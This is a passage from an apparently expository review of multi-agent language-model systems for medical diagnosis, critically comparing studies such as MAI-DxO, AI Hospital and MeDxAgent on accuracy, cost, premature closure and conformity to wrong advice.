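This case illustrates well how a panel can change course, but the transcript marks several results as invented by the Gatekeeper, including the normal IgG4 level, the X-rays and the biopsy findings. Of the results that pointed to Erdheim-Chester disease, only the mutation came from the published case. Since the Gatekeeper knows the diagnosis, the case is weaker evidence that the panel would have found the disease in a hospital, where results may point less clearly to one diagnosis.

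### Accuracy and cost on 304 cases

Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on OpenAI's o3 and compared it with o3 working alone on all 304 cases in their benchmark.

| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| One panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| One panel with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The costs are estimates of what a patient in the United States would pay for the tests, plus $300 for each physician visit. A series of questions counts as one visit, so questions are cheap compared with most scans. These figures exclude the cost of running the language model, which is about 15 cents per case.

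MAI-DxO also improved the accuracy of models from several other companies. The average gain across all the models tested was 11 percentage points, and weaker models gained more. Nori and colleagues suggest that writing out a differential and choosing tests systematically help weaker models with reasoning they struggle to do unaided.

One case illustrates the difference between o3 working alone and the panel. The patient was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility that the patient had been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

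The question about hand sanitizer was valuable, as measured by information gain, only because the panel's list already included a toxin. But the idea of a toxin came from Dr. Hypothesis, who keeps that list, not from an objection by Dr. Challenger. A single model told to list possible causes before ordering tests might have thought of it too.

The most widely repeated result is probably the comparison with physicians, who diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly at an average cost of $2,963. The 21 physicians, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, practised in the United States or the United Kingdom and had a median of 12 years' experience. All 21 worked only on the 56 newest cases, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had chosen for their difficulty and teaching value.

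Each physician worked alone through a text chat. Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines, language models and other online medical sources so that they couldn't find the published answers. In ordinary practice, generalists could look things up, ask a colleague or refer many of these patients to a specialist. The best physician was right 41% of the time, while the panel correctly diagnosed 83.9% of the same 56 cases.

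The gap is large, but it is little evidence about deliberation, because the physicians had no colleagues to consult and o3 without a panel was also far more accurate than they were. Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with individual physicians or with hospital teams. A group of physicians working on the same cases would have been a more natural comparison for a panel.

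### What the debate itself contributed

The single panel diagnosed ten more of the 304 cases correctly than o3 alone, a net gain that could be due to chance. Nori and colleagues tested this by repeatedly swapping the two systems' results at random within each case and checking how often a gain this large appeared. The gains were statistically significant for every model except OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, for which the clear benefit was lower cost.

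The cost comparison has a simpler problem. The single model's prompt contained instructions to order tests and ask questions, the format for doing so, and a reminder to gather enough information to reach a diagnosis, but nothing about cost. The panel had a member whose only job was to save money. We would expect o3 to order fewer expensive tests if instructed to, with or without a debate.

The panel and the single model differed in other ways too:

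- The panel's instructions told it to keep a ranked differential and look for contrary evidence, while the single model's did not.
- The panel could request at most five questions or three tests at a time. The single model's prompt set no such limit.
- When the panel in the printed transcript gave its diagnosis, an automatic message asked whether it was quite sure and suggested further questions or tests. The single model's printed prompt contains no such check.

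Each of these could improve a single agent without any deliberation. The final check, for example, directly guards against premature closure. Limiting requests can also reduce cost. On the 56 newest cases, the panel's average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991 when it made one request at a time, while its accuracy stayed at 83.9%.

Nori and colleagues also developed MAI-DxO on 248 of the cases, mainly with GPT-4.1, while giving the single models a deliberately minimal prompt. The improvements held up on the 56 cases they had kept aside, so the design wasn't merely fitted to the development cases. But a carefully developed prompt for a single agent might also have done better than the minimal one on new cases.

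None of the published variants removes the debate while leaving everything else in place, which would be needed to measure what the debate contributed. One variant answers from the opening description alone, another can only ask questions, and others add a budget or combine several panels. The appendix compares single requests with batches, but neither it nor the main text reports a test of the panel without Dr. Challenger or any other single role. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for MAI-DxO as a complete system than for debate.

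This gap matters more because one model plays every role. Dr. Challenger has the same medical knowledge as Dr. Hypothesis, and in the printed transcript each role contributes only a line or two before the panel orders tests. If o3 were given a single prompt to list its hypotheses, argue against the first, and check the price, it might produce almost the same text. We could reasonably call this deliberation or a checklist, and we can't determine from the experiment whether the difference matters.

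In the version that scored 85.5%, several panels work through the case independently and another panel chooses the final diagnosis. Its gain over o3 alone was statistically significant, but combining several attempts can help even without debate, as the arithmetic of voting showed for exam questions. This version therefore needs a different control, in which several independent consultations by o3 alone are combined in the same way. Nori and colleagues don't report that comparison.

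Other researchers have since tested MAI-DxO on a different simulator. *GraphDx* (2026) compares it with direct prompting on DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-k2 and Llama-3.3. It uses the same simulated patient, source of test results and judge for every method, which removes one possible source of bias. However, it again compares a panel with detailed roles to a model with a direct prompt, so it can't isolate the effect of the debate either.

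### Pooling facts from separate consultations

All the roles in one MAI-DxO panel see the same answers. A panel can also have its doctors consult the patient separately and then compare what they learn. One doctor might learn that the chest pain began suddenly on a walk, while another orders a D-dimer test and gets a high result. Either finding alone might not be enough for a diagnosis, but together they would give the doctors good reason to suspect a clot.

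If each doctor has a 50% chance of ordering the D-dimer, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one orders it is 75% with two doctors and 87.5% with three. If they always overlook the same tests, adding doctors doesn't help. Pooling works best when the doctors ask different questions, which is more likely if they run on different models.

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Hospital*, built such a panel and tested it on 506 Chinese medical records. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the two doctors, and a larger version added Wenxin-4.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The procedure has four steps:

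1. Each doctor questions the simulated patient and requests tests separately.
2. The doctors report their facts to a central agent, which checks disputed points with the patient and the results agent and writes a shared summary.
3. The central agent lists the doctors' disagreements about the diagnosis. Each doctor reads the others' reports and revises its own.
4. The discussion ends when no disagreement remains or the panel reaches a limit on rounds, and the central agent writes the final report.

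If two doctors disagree about whether the man's leg is swollen, for example, the central agent can ask him.

GPT-4 graded the reports against the medical records on a four-point scale. The researchers converted these grades to scores from 0 to 100, which are not percentages of correct diagnoses.

| Doctor or panel | Symptoms | Examinations | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 66.4 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
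| GPT-4 alone | 69.0 | 25.1 | 29.4 |
| Two doctors, without dispute resolution | 75.5 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Two doctors, with dispute resolution | 78.1 | 47.1 | 38.1 |
| Three doctors, with dispute resolution | 80.3 | 49.6 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 given all the facts in one step | 100 | 100 | 58.9 |

Both two-doctor panels scored much higher on examinations than either doctor alone. We would expect this if GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had ordered different tests. On diagnosis, the three-doctor panel closed about a third of the gap between GPT-4's score when consulting alone and its one-step score.

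Most of the improvement didn't depend on dispute resolution. Two doctors without it scored 6.2 points above GPT-4 on diagnosis, and dispute resolution added another 2.5. The 2.5-point gain is uncertain because the researchers estimate a margin of error of nearly three points for each score. In the version without dispute resolution, the doctors still discussed the case, but no central agent pointed out their disagreements. No version had the doctors pool their facts without discussing them, so we can't separate the benefit of pooling from the benefit of discussion.

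The panels also got more chances to gather evidence, because two doctors held two consultations and GPT-4 alone held one. GPT-4 might have found many of the same facts if it had consulted the patient twice or received a list of commonly forgotten tests after its first attempt. Fan and colleagues didn't test either alternative.

Patients in these records can have several diseases, so the researchers also scored each report by matching its diseases to those in the record. GPT-4 alone named 1.5 diseases per patient on average and found 21.6% of those recorded. The three-doctor panel named 3.2 and found 36.5%. The panel found more partly because it named more, and a smaller share of the diseases it named were correct (39.6%, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4 alone). The panel still scored higher, 38.0 to 30.3, on a measure that balances missed diseases and wrong ones.

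The errors GPT-4 made alone suggest how much pooling could help. Fan and colleagues reviewed 219 consultations in which its diagnosis received the lowest mark. In 99, it failed to order a necessary test, such as an abdominal ultrasound that would have shown gallstones. In another 52, it focused on a complication, such as a swollen foot, and missed the underlying disease, such as diabetes. The remaining 68 were errors of judgement, some made with complete information. Test results from a second doctor could correct many of the errors in the first group, but correcting those in the last group would require better reasoning.

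### Adding and removing agents

*MEDDxAgent* (Rose, Hung and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to compare a larger system with its parts after the same number of questions. A central program first has a doctor agent question a simulated patient. It then calls one agent that searches the medical literature and another that ranks the possible diagnoses, and passes information between them. The system receives a list of possible diseases, so its task is easier than diagnosis without one.

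With GPT-4o and five questions per patient, the first choice was correct in the following shares of cases, with 100 cases in each set:

| Agents used | Respiratory diseases | Skin diseases | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning alone | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| With the literature agent | 52% | 49% | 40% |
| With the diagnosis agent | 72% | 40% | 50% |
| With both | 74% | 52% | 51% |

The full system was much better than questioning alone, but it beat the better of the two smaller systems by only one to three cases in each set. With Llama-3.1-70B, the results varied more. The full system beat the best smaller system by 11 points on respiratory diseases and 10 on rare diseases, but scored 5 points lower on skin diseases.

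Some of the benefit came from information about other patients. For respiratory and rare diseases, the diagnosis agent received five solved cases that resembled the current one. When GPT-4o had the patient's full details, these examples alone raised its accuracy on respiratory diseases from 69% to 96%. Rose and colleagues emphasize that their system reached 86% after 15 questions, more than the 69% GPT-4o scored with full details but no examples. It is fairer to compare the 86% with the 96%, because both systems then have similar solved cases. In that comparison, having to ask for the patient's details lowered accuracy by ten points.

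In another version of the system, the central program decided which agent to call next. With GPT-4o, this version was two to five points less accurate than a fixed order on all three sets after three rounds. The Llama models often kept questioning the patient when they could have searched the literature or revised the diagnosis.

The DDO study tests more directly who should choose the questions. In its system, a small program proposes several symptoms to ask about, and a language model picks one. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded useful questions and correct diagnoses. A separate agent estimates the probability of each disease. Jia and colleagues removed each of the two questioners in turn and kept the diagnosing agent, so differences in accuracy should mainly reflect the evidence gathered. All versions asked roughly ten questions per patient.

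| Who chooses the question | 5 possible diseases | 12 possible diseases | 27 possible diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained program and language model | 87.5% | 79.5% | 63.6% |
| Trained program alone | 84.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% |
| Language model alone | 77.7% | 73.6% | 60.3% |

The trained program and the language model did best together, but most of the advantage came from the program. Adding the program to the language model raised accuracy by 3.3 to 9.8 points, while adding the language model to the program raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. The language model was the small Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one might contribute more.

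The simulated patient may also have helped the trained program. When a record doesn't mention a symptom, DDO's patient uses the true disease to decide whether the symptom is probably present. Training rewarded the program for asking about symptoms that are common in the true disease, and this patient's answers to those questions help reveal the disease. The program's advantage could be smaller with real patients, who often lack textbook symptoms.

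MedAgentSim is harder to use as evidence about panels. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes it as a simulation with doctor, patient and measurement agents, in which the system improves by reasoning step by step and reusing experience from earlier cases. A single doctor agent could do both, so an improvement wouldn't by itself be evidence that deliberation helps.

*CDPR* (2026) reports that one model trained to choose examinations outperforms multi-agent deliberation. It also reports that deliberation makes diagnosis more expensive, because the agents reopen the case in each round and tend to request more confirmatory tests. Extra tests can be worthwhile, though. On the hardest of the paper's three sets of cases, *CDPR*'s 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.1%, while a larger model that tended to order more tests scored 34.2%.

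The finding on cost is the opposite of Nori and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible because their system, MAI-DxO, lets one role veto expensive tests. Without such a role, little keeps a panel from ordering more tests to confirm a diagnosis. Whether a panel saves money may depend more on the veto than on the discussion.

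## When added agents lower accuracy in a consultation

Adding agents can make a diagnostic system less accurate as well as more expensive. The most detailed evidence comes from MeDxAgent, because Sanghvi and colleagues added its parts one at a time and reported the accuracy after each change. They ran it on GPT-4o, tested it on all 4,421 cases in MeDxBench, and kept the same simulated patient and judge throughout.

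### Building MeDxAgent one part at a time

The baseline has two agents. One questions the patient, and after every answer, the other names three candidate diagnoses and gives each a confidence score. The questioner doesn't see the candidates.

Sanghvi and colleagues began by improving the questioner's instructions. They told it how many turns remained and required it to ask for age and sex in the first turn. They then showed it the candidate diagnoses from turn 10 onwards and told it to ask questions that would separate them. This version scored 52.8%, and they tried adding four agents to it:

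- A summariser rewrites the dialogue as a short case summary.
- A specialist ensemble has ten physicians each propose three diagnoses, and a selector chooses among them.
- A knowledge-graph agent searches a medical database for diseases that match the patient's symptoms.
- An evidence-gap agent lists missing information for the questioner to ask about next.

| System | Accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
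| Baseline | 47.1% | 16.3 |
| Better instructions | 51.7% | 16.2 |
| Better instructions, and questions aimed at the candidates from turn 10 | 52.8% | 16.0 |
| The 52.8% system with the summariser | 54.9% | 19.2 |
| The 52.8% system with the specialist ensemble | 51.1% | 15.3 |
| The 52.8% system with the knowledge graph | 51.7% | 16.5 |
| The 52.8% system with the evidence-gap agent | 50.6% | 19.0 |
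| The 52.8% system with all four agents | 57.4% | 19.2 |
| One model with the complete case | 66.8% | – |

The average turns come from dividing each version's total number of turns by the number of cases.

Three of the four agents lowered accuracy when added alone, but the system with all four was the most accurate. Removing any one agent from it lowered accuracy, to 54.4% without the summariser and to between 55.5% and 56.0% without one of the others. A designer who tested each agent separately and kept those that helped would have kept only the summariser.

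The better instructions raised accuracy by 4.6 points, the same gain as the four agents together. In 39 cases involving children, for example, the baseline had assumed the patient was an adult and missed diseases specific to the child's age. An instruction to ask for the age first fixed this without another agent.

Some of the losses in accuracy are small. The averages give equal weight to the five datasets in MeDxBench, although CRAFT-MD contributes only 200 cases and MedQA almost 1,500. If every case counts equally, the knowledge graph lowers accuracy by half a point, or about 21 patients, which could be chance. The specialist ensemble lowers it by one point, and the evidence-gap agent by 2.7 points, or about 120 patients.

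None of these agents argue with one another, so the experiment is better evidence about adding agents than about discussion. The same failures could also affect panels that do discuss the case.

### Agreement that ends the consultation early

A single model already tends to commit to an answer too soon. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions and gave them to five models. The models chose a wrong option 55% to 81% of the time. Instructions that stressed safety reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

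Sanghvi and colleagues argue that the specialist ensemble makes this tendency worse. Several specialists name the same disease, the selector treats their agreement as further support, and its confidence passes the 95% threshold that ends the consultation.

Suppose a doctor thinks two diseases are equally likely, then learns of a symptom that is three times as common in the first as in the second. The odds become 3:1 in favour of the first disease, a probability of 75%. If three specialists read about this symptom and all favour the first disease, the probability is still 75%, because they have only one symptom between them. A selector that mistakenly counts their opinions as three independent pieces of evidence would get odds of 27:1, or 96%, and stop.

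Something similar happens in a consultation that Sanghvi and colleagues print in full. A man with abdominal pain and jaundice had an inflammatory mass in his liver caused by IgG4-related disease. At turn 11, the ensemble gave 95% confidence to a related inflammation of the bile ducts, partly because "multiple specialists agree". On its own, the ensemble would have stopped there with the wrong diagnosis. In the full system, a further selector put the confidence at 90%, so the system kept asking questions, and an ultrasound result at turn 17 led to the right diagnosis.

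This case isn't a clean test of gathering evidence, though. Sanghvi and colleagues had meant to delete the correct diagnosis from every case, but the patient had already named the liver mass at turn 6, when the doctor asked about past illnesses.

Early stopping also seems too rare to explain the whole loss. The ensemble shortened the average consultation by only 0.7 turns. When Sanghvi and colleagues made the 52.8% system use all 20 turns in every case, which added four turns on average, its accuracy didn't change. Losing 0.7 turns is therefore unlikely to have lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, unless the ensemble stops early mainly in the cases where more questions would have helped.

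The results for individual datasets give little sign that shorter consultations explain the ensemble's lower accuracy. Full-length consultations clearly helped on only one dataset, the case reports from PubMed, where they raised accuracy from 61.1% to 64.4%. The ensemble lost just half a point there, but it lost six points on the CRAFT-MD cases, where using all 20 turns had made almost no difference. Running the ensemble for 20 turns would settle the question, but Sanghvi and colleagues don't report doing so.

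They also attribute the knowledge graph's poor result to early stopping, but consultations with the graph were slightly longer than those without it, at 16.5 turns against 16.0. Their other explanation fits better. The graph matches diseases to symptoms and ignores test results, and they found that the selector gives the graph's suggestions too much weight.

The choice of specialists may be another reason for the ensemble's loss. Infectious disease is the largest specialty in MeDxBench, with 11.1% of the cases, but the ensemble has no infectious disease specialist. Every member must still name exactly three diagnoses, so a patient with an infection gets 27 suggestions from specialists in other fields and three from a general physician. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* avoids this by letting specialists vote "neutral", so an addiction specialist can abstain on a case of a narrowed neck artery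 instead of adding noise with a forced vote.

The full system's errors suggest that its specialists may pull diagnoses towards their own fields. The system beat the baseline in 19 of 20 specialties, all except emergency medicine. The ensemble has no emergency medicine specialist, and the system's answers in that specialty often shifted towards neurology and lung disease, which do have specialists.

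### More evidence about the wrong disease

The evidence-gap agent lowered accuracy the most, from 52.8% to 50.6%, even though it obtained more information. With the agent, consultations ran three turns longer, and the patient replied "I don't know" in 57.4% of turns, down from 60.0%. As a result, the number of questions that got an informative reply rose from about 6.4 to 8.1 per consultation.

Sanghvi and colleagues attribute the loss to confirmation bias. The agent looks for missing evidence for each candidate diagnosis, but it tends to pursue the leading one. If that diagnosis is wrong, the doctor keeps collecting details about a disease the patient doesn't have.

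This could easily happen to the man with the clot in his lung. Suppose the leading diagnosis is angina, chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. The missing evidence for angina includes his smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and whether the pain eases with rest. The doctor asks about all four, and every answer fits angina. The questions are reasonable and the answers are true, but a D-dimer test would be more useful than any of them.

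This explanation is plausible, but it is unproven because Sanghvi and colleagues don't report how many questions were meant to confirm the leading diagnosis and how many could have refuted it.

### Asking about hypotheses too soon

The largest loss of accuracy in the experiment came from changing when the questioner first saw the candidate diagnoses, without adding an agent.

| Questions aimed at the candidates | Accuracy |
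|---|---|
| From turn 2 | 34.7% |
| From turn 5 | 50.4% |
| From turn 10 | 52.8% |
| Never | 51.7% |

The first figure is less surprising given how little the doctor knows at turn 2. In the printed consultation, the man with jaundice had told the doctor only his age, his sex and that he was in prison. From this, the diagnosing agent proposed chronic lung disease, high blood pressure and diabetes. A questioner trying to tell these three apart would ask about his breathing or his blood sugar before hearing about his abdomen.

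Questions about the candidate diseases yield little information if the patient's disease isn't among them. Even at the end of the consultation, the full system's three candidates included the correct diagnosis in only 68.0% of cases, so in nearly a third of cases the final questions targeted three wrong diseases.

The questioner's instructions change at the switch, so timing may not be the only cause of the difference between turn 2 and turn 10, although Sanghvi and colleagues present it that way. The general instructions tell the questioner to avoid tunnel vision and to change the subject when the patient keeps answering "I don't know". The printed instructions for separating candidates contain neither rule. This may be why the share of "I don't know" replies rose to 68.7%, the highest of any version, when the switch came at turn 2. Keeping both rules after the switch might have prevented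 some of the damage.

The turn-2 version also distorts one of their general findings. Across the 15 versions they tested, those that drew more "I don't know" replies tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.79). Without the turn-2 version, which was the worst design, the correlation is only −0.25. Among the other 14 versions, then, drawing fewer "I don't know" replies is a weak guide to accuracy. The evidence-gap agent's result also suggests this.

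Physicians form hypotheses early and use them to choose questions, so the result isn't a reason to avoid hypotheses. However, a fixed turn is a crude rule for when to start targeted questions, which may be justified by turn 3 if few diseases cause the opening complaint but may still be premature at turn 12 if the complaint is vague.

### Why the agents did better together

Sanghvi and colleagues suggest that three agents that each lower accuracy when added alone succeed in the full system because they correct one another's weaknesses. In their account, the summariser gives the specialists and the knowledge graph a clear description of the case. The specialists and the knowledge graph then propose a more varied list of diseases, so the evidence-gap agent has more than one hypothesis to investigate. They also believe that the specialist ensemble and the knowledge graph balance each other's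 overconfidence, because the full system used more turns than either did alone.

The number of turns only weakly supports this balance. The summariser alone lengthened consultations to 19.2 turns, the same as in the full system, so it could account for the whole increase. In the full system, 88.9% of consultations ran to turn 20.

The ensemble, the knowledge graph and the evidence-gap agent seem able to work together without the summariser. They scored 54.4% without it, 1.6 points more than the system with none of the four. This is better evidence that the three complement one another, but the reason is still unclear. For example, the evidence-gap agent might keep the ensemble from stopping too soon, or the ensemble might give the evidence-gap agent better hypotheses.

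### The same system on other models

Sanghvi and colleagues also ran the system on Grok-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with the same instructions and confidence threshold. They conclude that the design transfers and that each layer consistently improves on the baseline, but the averages of their published scores on the five datasets support a weaker claim.

| Model | Baseline | Before the four agents | With the four agents | Complete case |
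|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Grok-4.1 | 51.5% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.6% | 54.7% | 54.5% | 69.3% |

The four agents added 4.6 points with GPT-4o, about one point with Grok-4.1 and nothing with DeepSeek-V3.2. The complete system beat the baseline with all three models, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 the whole gain came from how the system asked questions.

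On the PubMed cases, the full system was less accurate than the baseline with both of the other models. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 63.8% with Grok-4.1 and from 65.8% to 60.5% with DeepSeek-V3.2, so each model diagnosed over 50 fewer patients correctly. Most of this loss appeared when the four agents were added. With GPT-4o, the full system had scored almost six percentage points above the baseline on the same cases.

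Sanghvi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o gained more because it had more room to improve. That might apply to Grok-4.1, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had nearly as much room as GPT-4o. It started 17.8 points below its score with the complete case, compared with 19.7 for GPT-4o, but gained only 3.0 points, compared with 10.3. The confidence threshold is another possible cause. They chose 95% using a set of validation cases, and another model may report 95% confidence when it is much less likely to be right. They don't report the turns at which the other two models stopped, which would help to test this.

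Some evidence also favours transfer. The PubMed cases come from VivaBench, an interactive test of single doctor agents introduced in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025). Under VivaBench's own procedure, MeDxAgent beat the single agent by 5.7 to 20.2 points with GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Pro. But this compares the whole of MeDxAgent with a different doctor agent, so MeDxAgent's better instructions could account for much of the difference.

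Adding or rearranging agents also had varied effects in AgentClinic. *Multi-Turn LLM Systems for Diagnostic Decision-Making*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes experiments that changed the agents' roles, their rules for interacting and the overall design. Some experiments limited the available information, the number of exchanges or the access to expertise. Diagnostic reasoning varied meaningfully between these arrangements, so a result for one panel may not hold for another with different roles or rules.

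### How the opening steers later questions

A doctor agent can skew its own evidence even when it works alone. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with single doctor agents and synthetic patients who had one to four diseases at once. The doctor could ask up to 20 questions and had to pick all of the patient's diseases from a list.

In the most direct experiment, 195 patients each had two equally severe diseases. Each patient had two consultations that differed only in which disease the opening described. GPT-5.6 named the disease from the opening 65% of the time and the other disease 32% of the time. Since each disease was described in the opening of one consultation, the opening must have caused the difference. Gemma-4, a smaller model, showed a weaker effect, at 58% and 41%. Both models had explicit instructions not to stop investigating after finding one likely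 disease.

Another analysis shows that the bias also affects the evidence the doctor gathers. After each question, a fresh copy of the doctor's model read the dialogue so far, without seeing the doctor's hypotheses, and named the diseases that the dialogue supported. In 216 consultations by four open models, the copy named the opening disease more often than an equally severe second disease. The gap was 8 percentage points at the start and 16 when the doctor stopped. The 95% interval for the later gap runs from 2 to 29 points, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

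Much like a specialist who joins a panel late, that reader has no earlier opinion to defend, but it can judge only the answers that the first doctor chose to collect. In 46% of the consultations, it did not name the second disease before the doctor stopped.

Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 normally asked a median of seven questions. When Kesmen and colleagues forced it to continue to twenty, it mostly added wrong diagnoses. By the end, it had correctly named an average of only 1.9 diseases in patients who had four.

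A further experiment by Kesmen and colleagues suggests that better questions would help. GPT-5.6 and a decision tree, a simple program trained to pick the most informative next question, chose from the same 49 questions about respiratory illness. The same statistical classifier then made diagnoses from each set of answers. For patients with two diseases, it identified both in 46% of cases using the answers to GPT-5.6's questions and in 73% using the answers to the tree's. GPT-5.6 nearly always asked 20 questions, while the tree averaged fewer than eight.

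The tree had an advantage because it had trained on patients from the same generator. GPT-5.6 also had trouble using good evidence. When it read the full record, it identified both diseases in only 26% of cases, compared with 79% for the classifier. A panel running on GPT-5.6 could therefore ask excellent questions and still miss many second diseases. Kesmen and colleagues switched off GPT-5.6's reasoning mode, and it might do better with the mode on.

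GPT-5.6 was more likely to consider a second disease when a finding pointed to it. It named the second disease in 51% of consultations when the opening included symptoms that both diseases share, compared with 37% when the symptoms belonged to the first disease alone. An agent that challenges the leading diagnosis, like the one in MAI-DxO, may therefore help mainly when its objection leads to a new question or test.

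### Agreement over a transcript and over a written case

Suppose the doctor suspects angina, asks only about that disease, and then orders an electrocardiogram and a troponin test. Both are normal, which doesn't rule out angina. Ten specialists read this dialogue, most of them name angina, and the selector's confidence rises high enough for it to stop.

Each specialist may have read the dialogue carefully and reasoned well from it, but none of them had a D-dimer result because nobody had ordered the test. Their agreement shows that the dialogue looks like angina, and it looks that way partly because the doctor suspected angina from the start.

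Panels that read a written case can also agree too soon. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), specialist agents discuss a complete case and stop once a majority favours one diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues found that some panels working on written cases suppressed a correct minority. But if one agent makes an early mistake, the others can still see findings such as a raised D-dimer in the written case. In a consultation, a panel that agrees too soon also stops gathering evidence.

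A reviewer who checks only a model's reasoning may not notice that patient data are missing. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) had 32 models request data on patients with blood cancers and related diseases over three rounds. The models requested 57% of the available data at first but only 26% in the last round, so they did not request genetic results that were critical for choosing a treatment. Their written reasoning usually scored well against a clinical rubric, but those scores did not track accuracy.

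Agreement is more informative when each agent gathers its own evidence. The diagnostic system MIRA-v2 performs the whole work-up of a patient five times and treats agreement among the five diagnoses as a sign of reliability. If it asks different questions each time, the five diagnoses are less likely to be missing the same information than diagnoses from specialists who all read one transcript. But the patient's initial complaint could still mislead all five runs in the same way.

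However, repeating the work-up may not be worth the expense. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) found that a confidence score from a single work-up separated right from wrong diagnoses about as well as agreement among five work-ups did. It also describes a patient with pancreatitis caused by gallstones, for whom the agent had ordered no pancreatic enzyme tests. When the researchers added the recorded result for one of these enzymes, lipase, the agent kept its diagnosis, but its confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to flag the case for clinician review.

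## Wrong advice and biased participants during a consultation

A doctor agent's own choice of questions can lead it towards the wrong disease, and so can a colleague's advice. Suppose another agent says that the man with chest pain probably has pericarditis. The doctor could use the normal electrocardiogram and the raised D-dimer to argue against this, but at turn 2 it has neither result. A model that reads the written case has both from the start.

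We might therefore expect wrong advice to do the most harm early in a consultation. A doctor that gathers the evidence itself shouldn't be more resistant to wrong advice than a reader that has the whole case, unless the doctor becomes attached to its own diagnosis, and then it would resist good advice too. None of the studies below gives one model the same wrong advice both during a consultation and with the whole case, so we have to compare different experiments.

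### Conformity and justified revision

Conformity means changing an answer to match the views of others who have offered no new evidence or sound argument. A revision is justified when it responds to a new finding, or to a colleague who points out that the doctor misread an earlier one. In the earlier exam example, the cardiologist made a justified revision when it noticed the normal troponin and switched to embolism, while the lung specialist conformed by deferring to the cardiologist.

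An opinion given without reasons can still be evidence. Suppose the doctor gives an embolism a probability of 70% and a heart attack 30%. A colleague who has examined the patient separately, and who tells these two diseases apart correctly 80% of the time, says it is a heart attack. The odds of an embolism fall from 7:3 to 7:12, a probability of 37%, so the doctor should change its leading diagnosis. But if the colleague runs on the same model and has only read the same dialogue, the doctor should barely change its original estimate.

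Counting how often a model changes its answer therefore can't measure conformity. A more useful test offers the model a right suggestion and a wrong one at the same point in the consultation. A model that revises for good reasons will adopt the right suggestion far more often than the wrong one, while a model that conforms will adopt both at similar rates.

### Holding on to an answer when the whole case is given

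Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, ran this kind of test on 17 models. Each model received a complete exam question but only two answer options, one right and one wrong. If it chose correctly, the next message offered another wrong option and asked it to stick or switch. The test continued until the model switched or no wrong options remained. These messages contained no arguments or new findings, so the model never had a good reason to abandon the right answer.

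In a second test, the model first had to reject a wrong option by choosing "none of the above". It then received either the right answer or another wrong one. The table shows results on MedQA for four of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, all options at once | Accuracy, options one at a time | Adopts a right suggestion | Adopts a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 93.1% | 4.2% |
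| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 92.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 91.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 47.7% | 49.2% |

Splitting the options over several turns lowered accuracy on MedQA for 14 of the 17 models, and the average fell from 57.4% to 41.0%. Small risks of error add up over a conversation, so a model that makes the right choice 95% of the time at each of three turns ends with the right answer only 86% of the time.

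GPT-5.2's score on MedQA barely fell, and the model clearly distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones. On harder cases from medical journals, however, it adopted 20.1% of wrong suggestions, and GPT-4o adopted 53.0%. Both adopted over 90% of right ones. Qwen-3-32B adopted right and wrong suggestions about equally often, as we would expect from pure conformity. Two smaller Qwen-3 models had almost identical scores, so the switching seems more likely to come from a fixed habit of changing answers when asked than from doubt about the medicine.

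The models had to answer without reasoning first, and might have kept more of their right answers if they had reread the case. Even so, the experiment shows that a model with all the evidence can still be misled by a bad suggestion.

### An early success against biased diagnoses

An older study found more hopeful results on written cases. For *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 16 cases in which cognitive bias had led doctors to a wrong diagnosis. Fifteen came from published reports and one from a doctor's own practice. The agents all ran on GPT-4 Turbo and read only what the doctors had known when they made the mistake.

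A junior resident, told to make quick assumptions, gave the first diagnosis. A second resident argued against it, a senior doctor looked for cognitive biases, and a recorder summarized the discussion. The first resident then named its two most likely diagnoses. Each case was run five times, for a total of 80 attempts. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80, but after discussion, one of the two final diagnoses was right in 61 (76%).

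In one case, a young woman had sharp chest pain that eased when she sat forward, and the doctors had read her X-ray as normal. The first resident diagnosed a pulmonary embolism. After discussion, it diagnosed a collapsed lung in all five runs, although the X-ray reading in her file had not changed.

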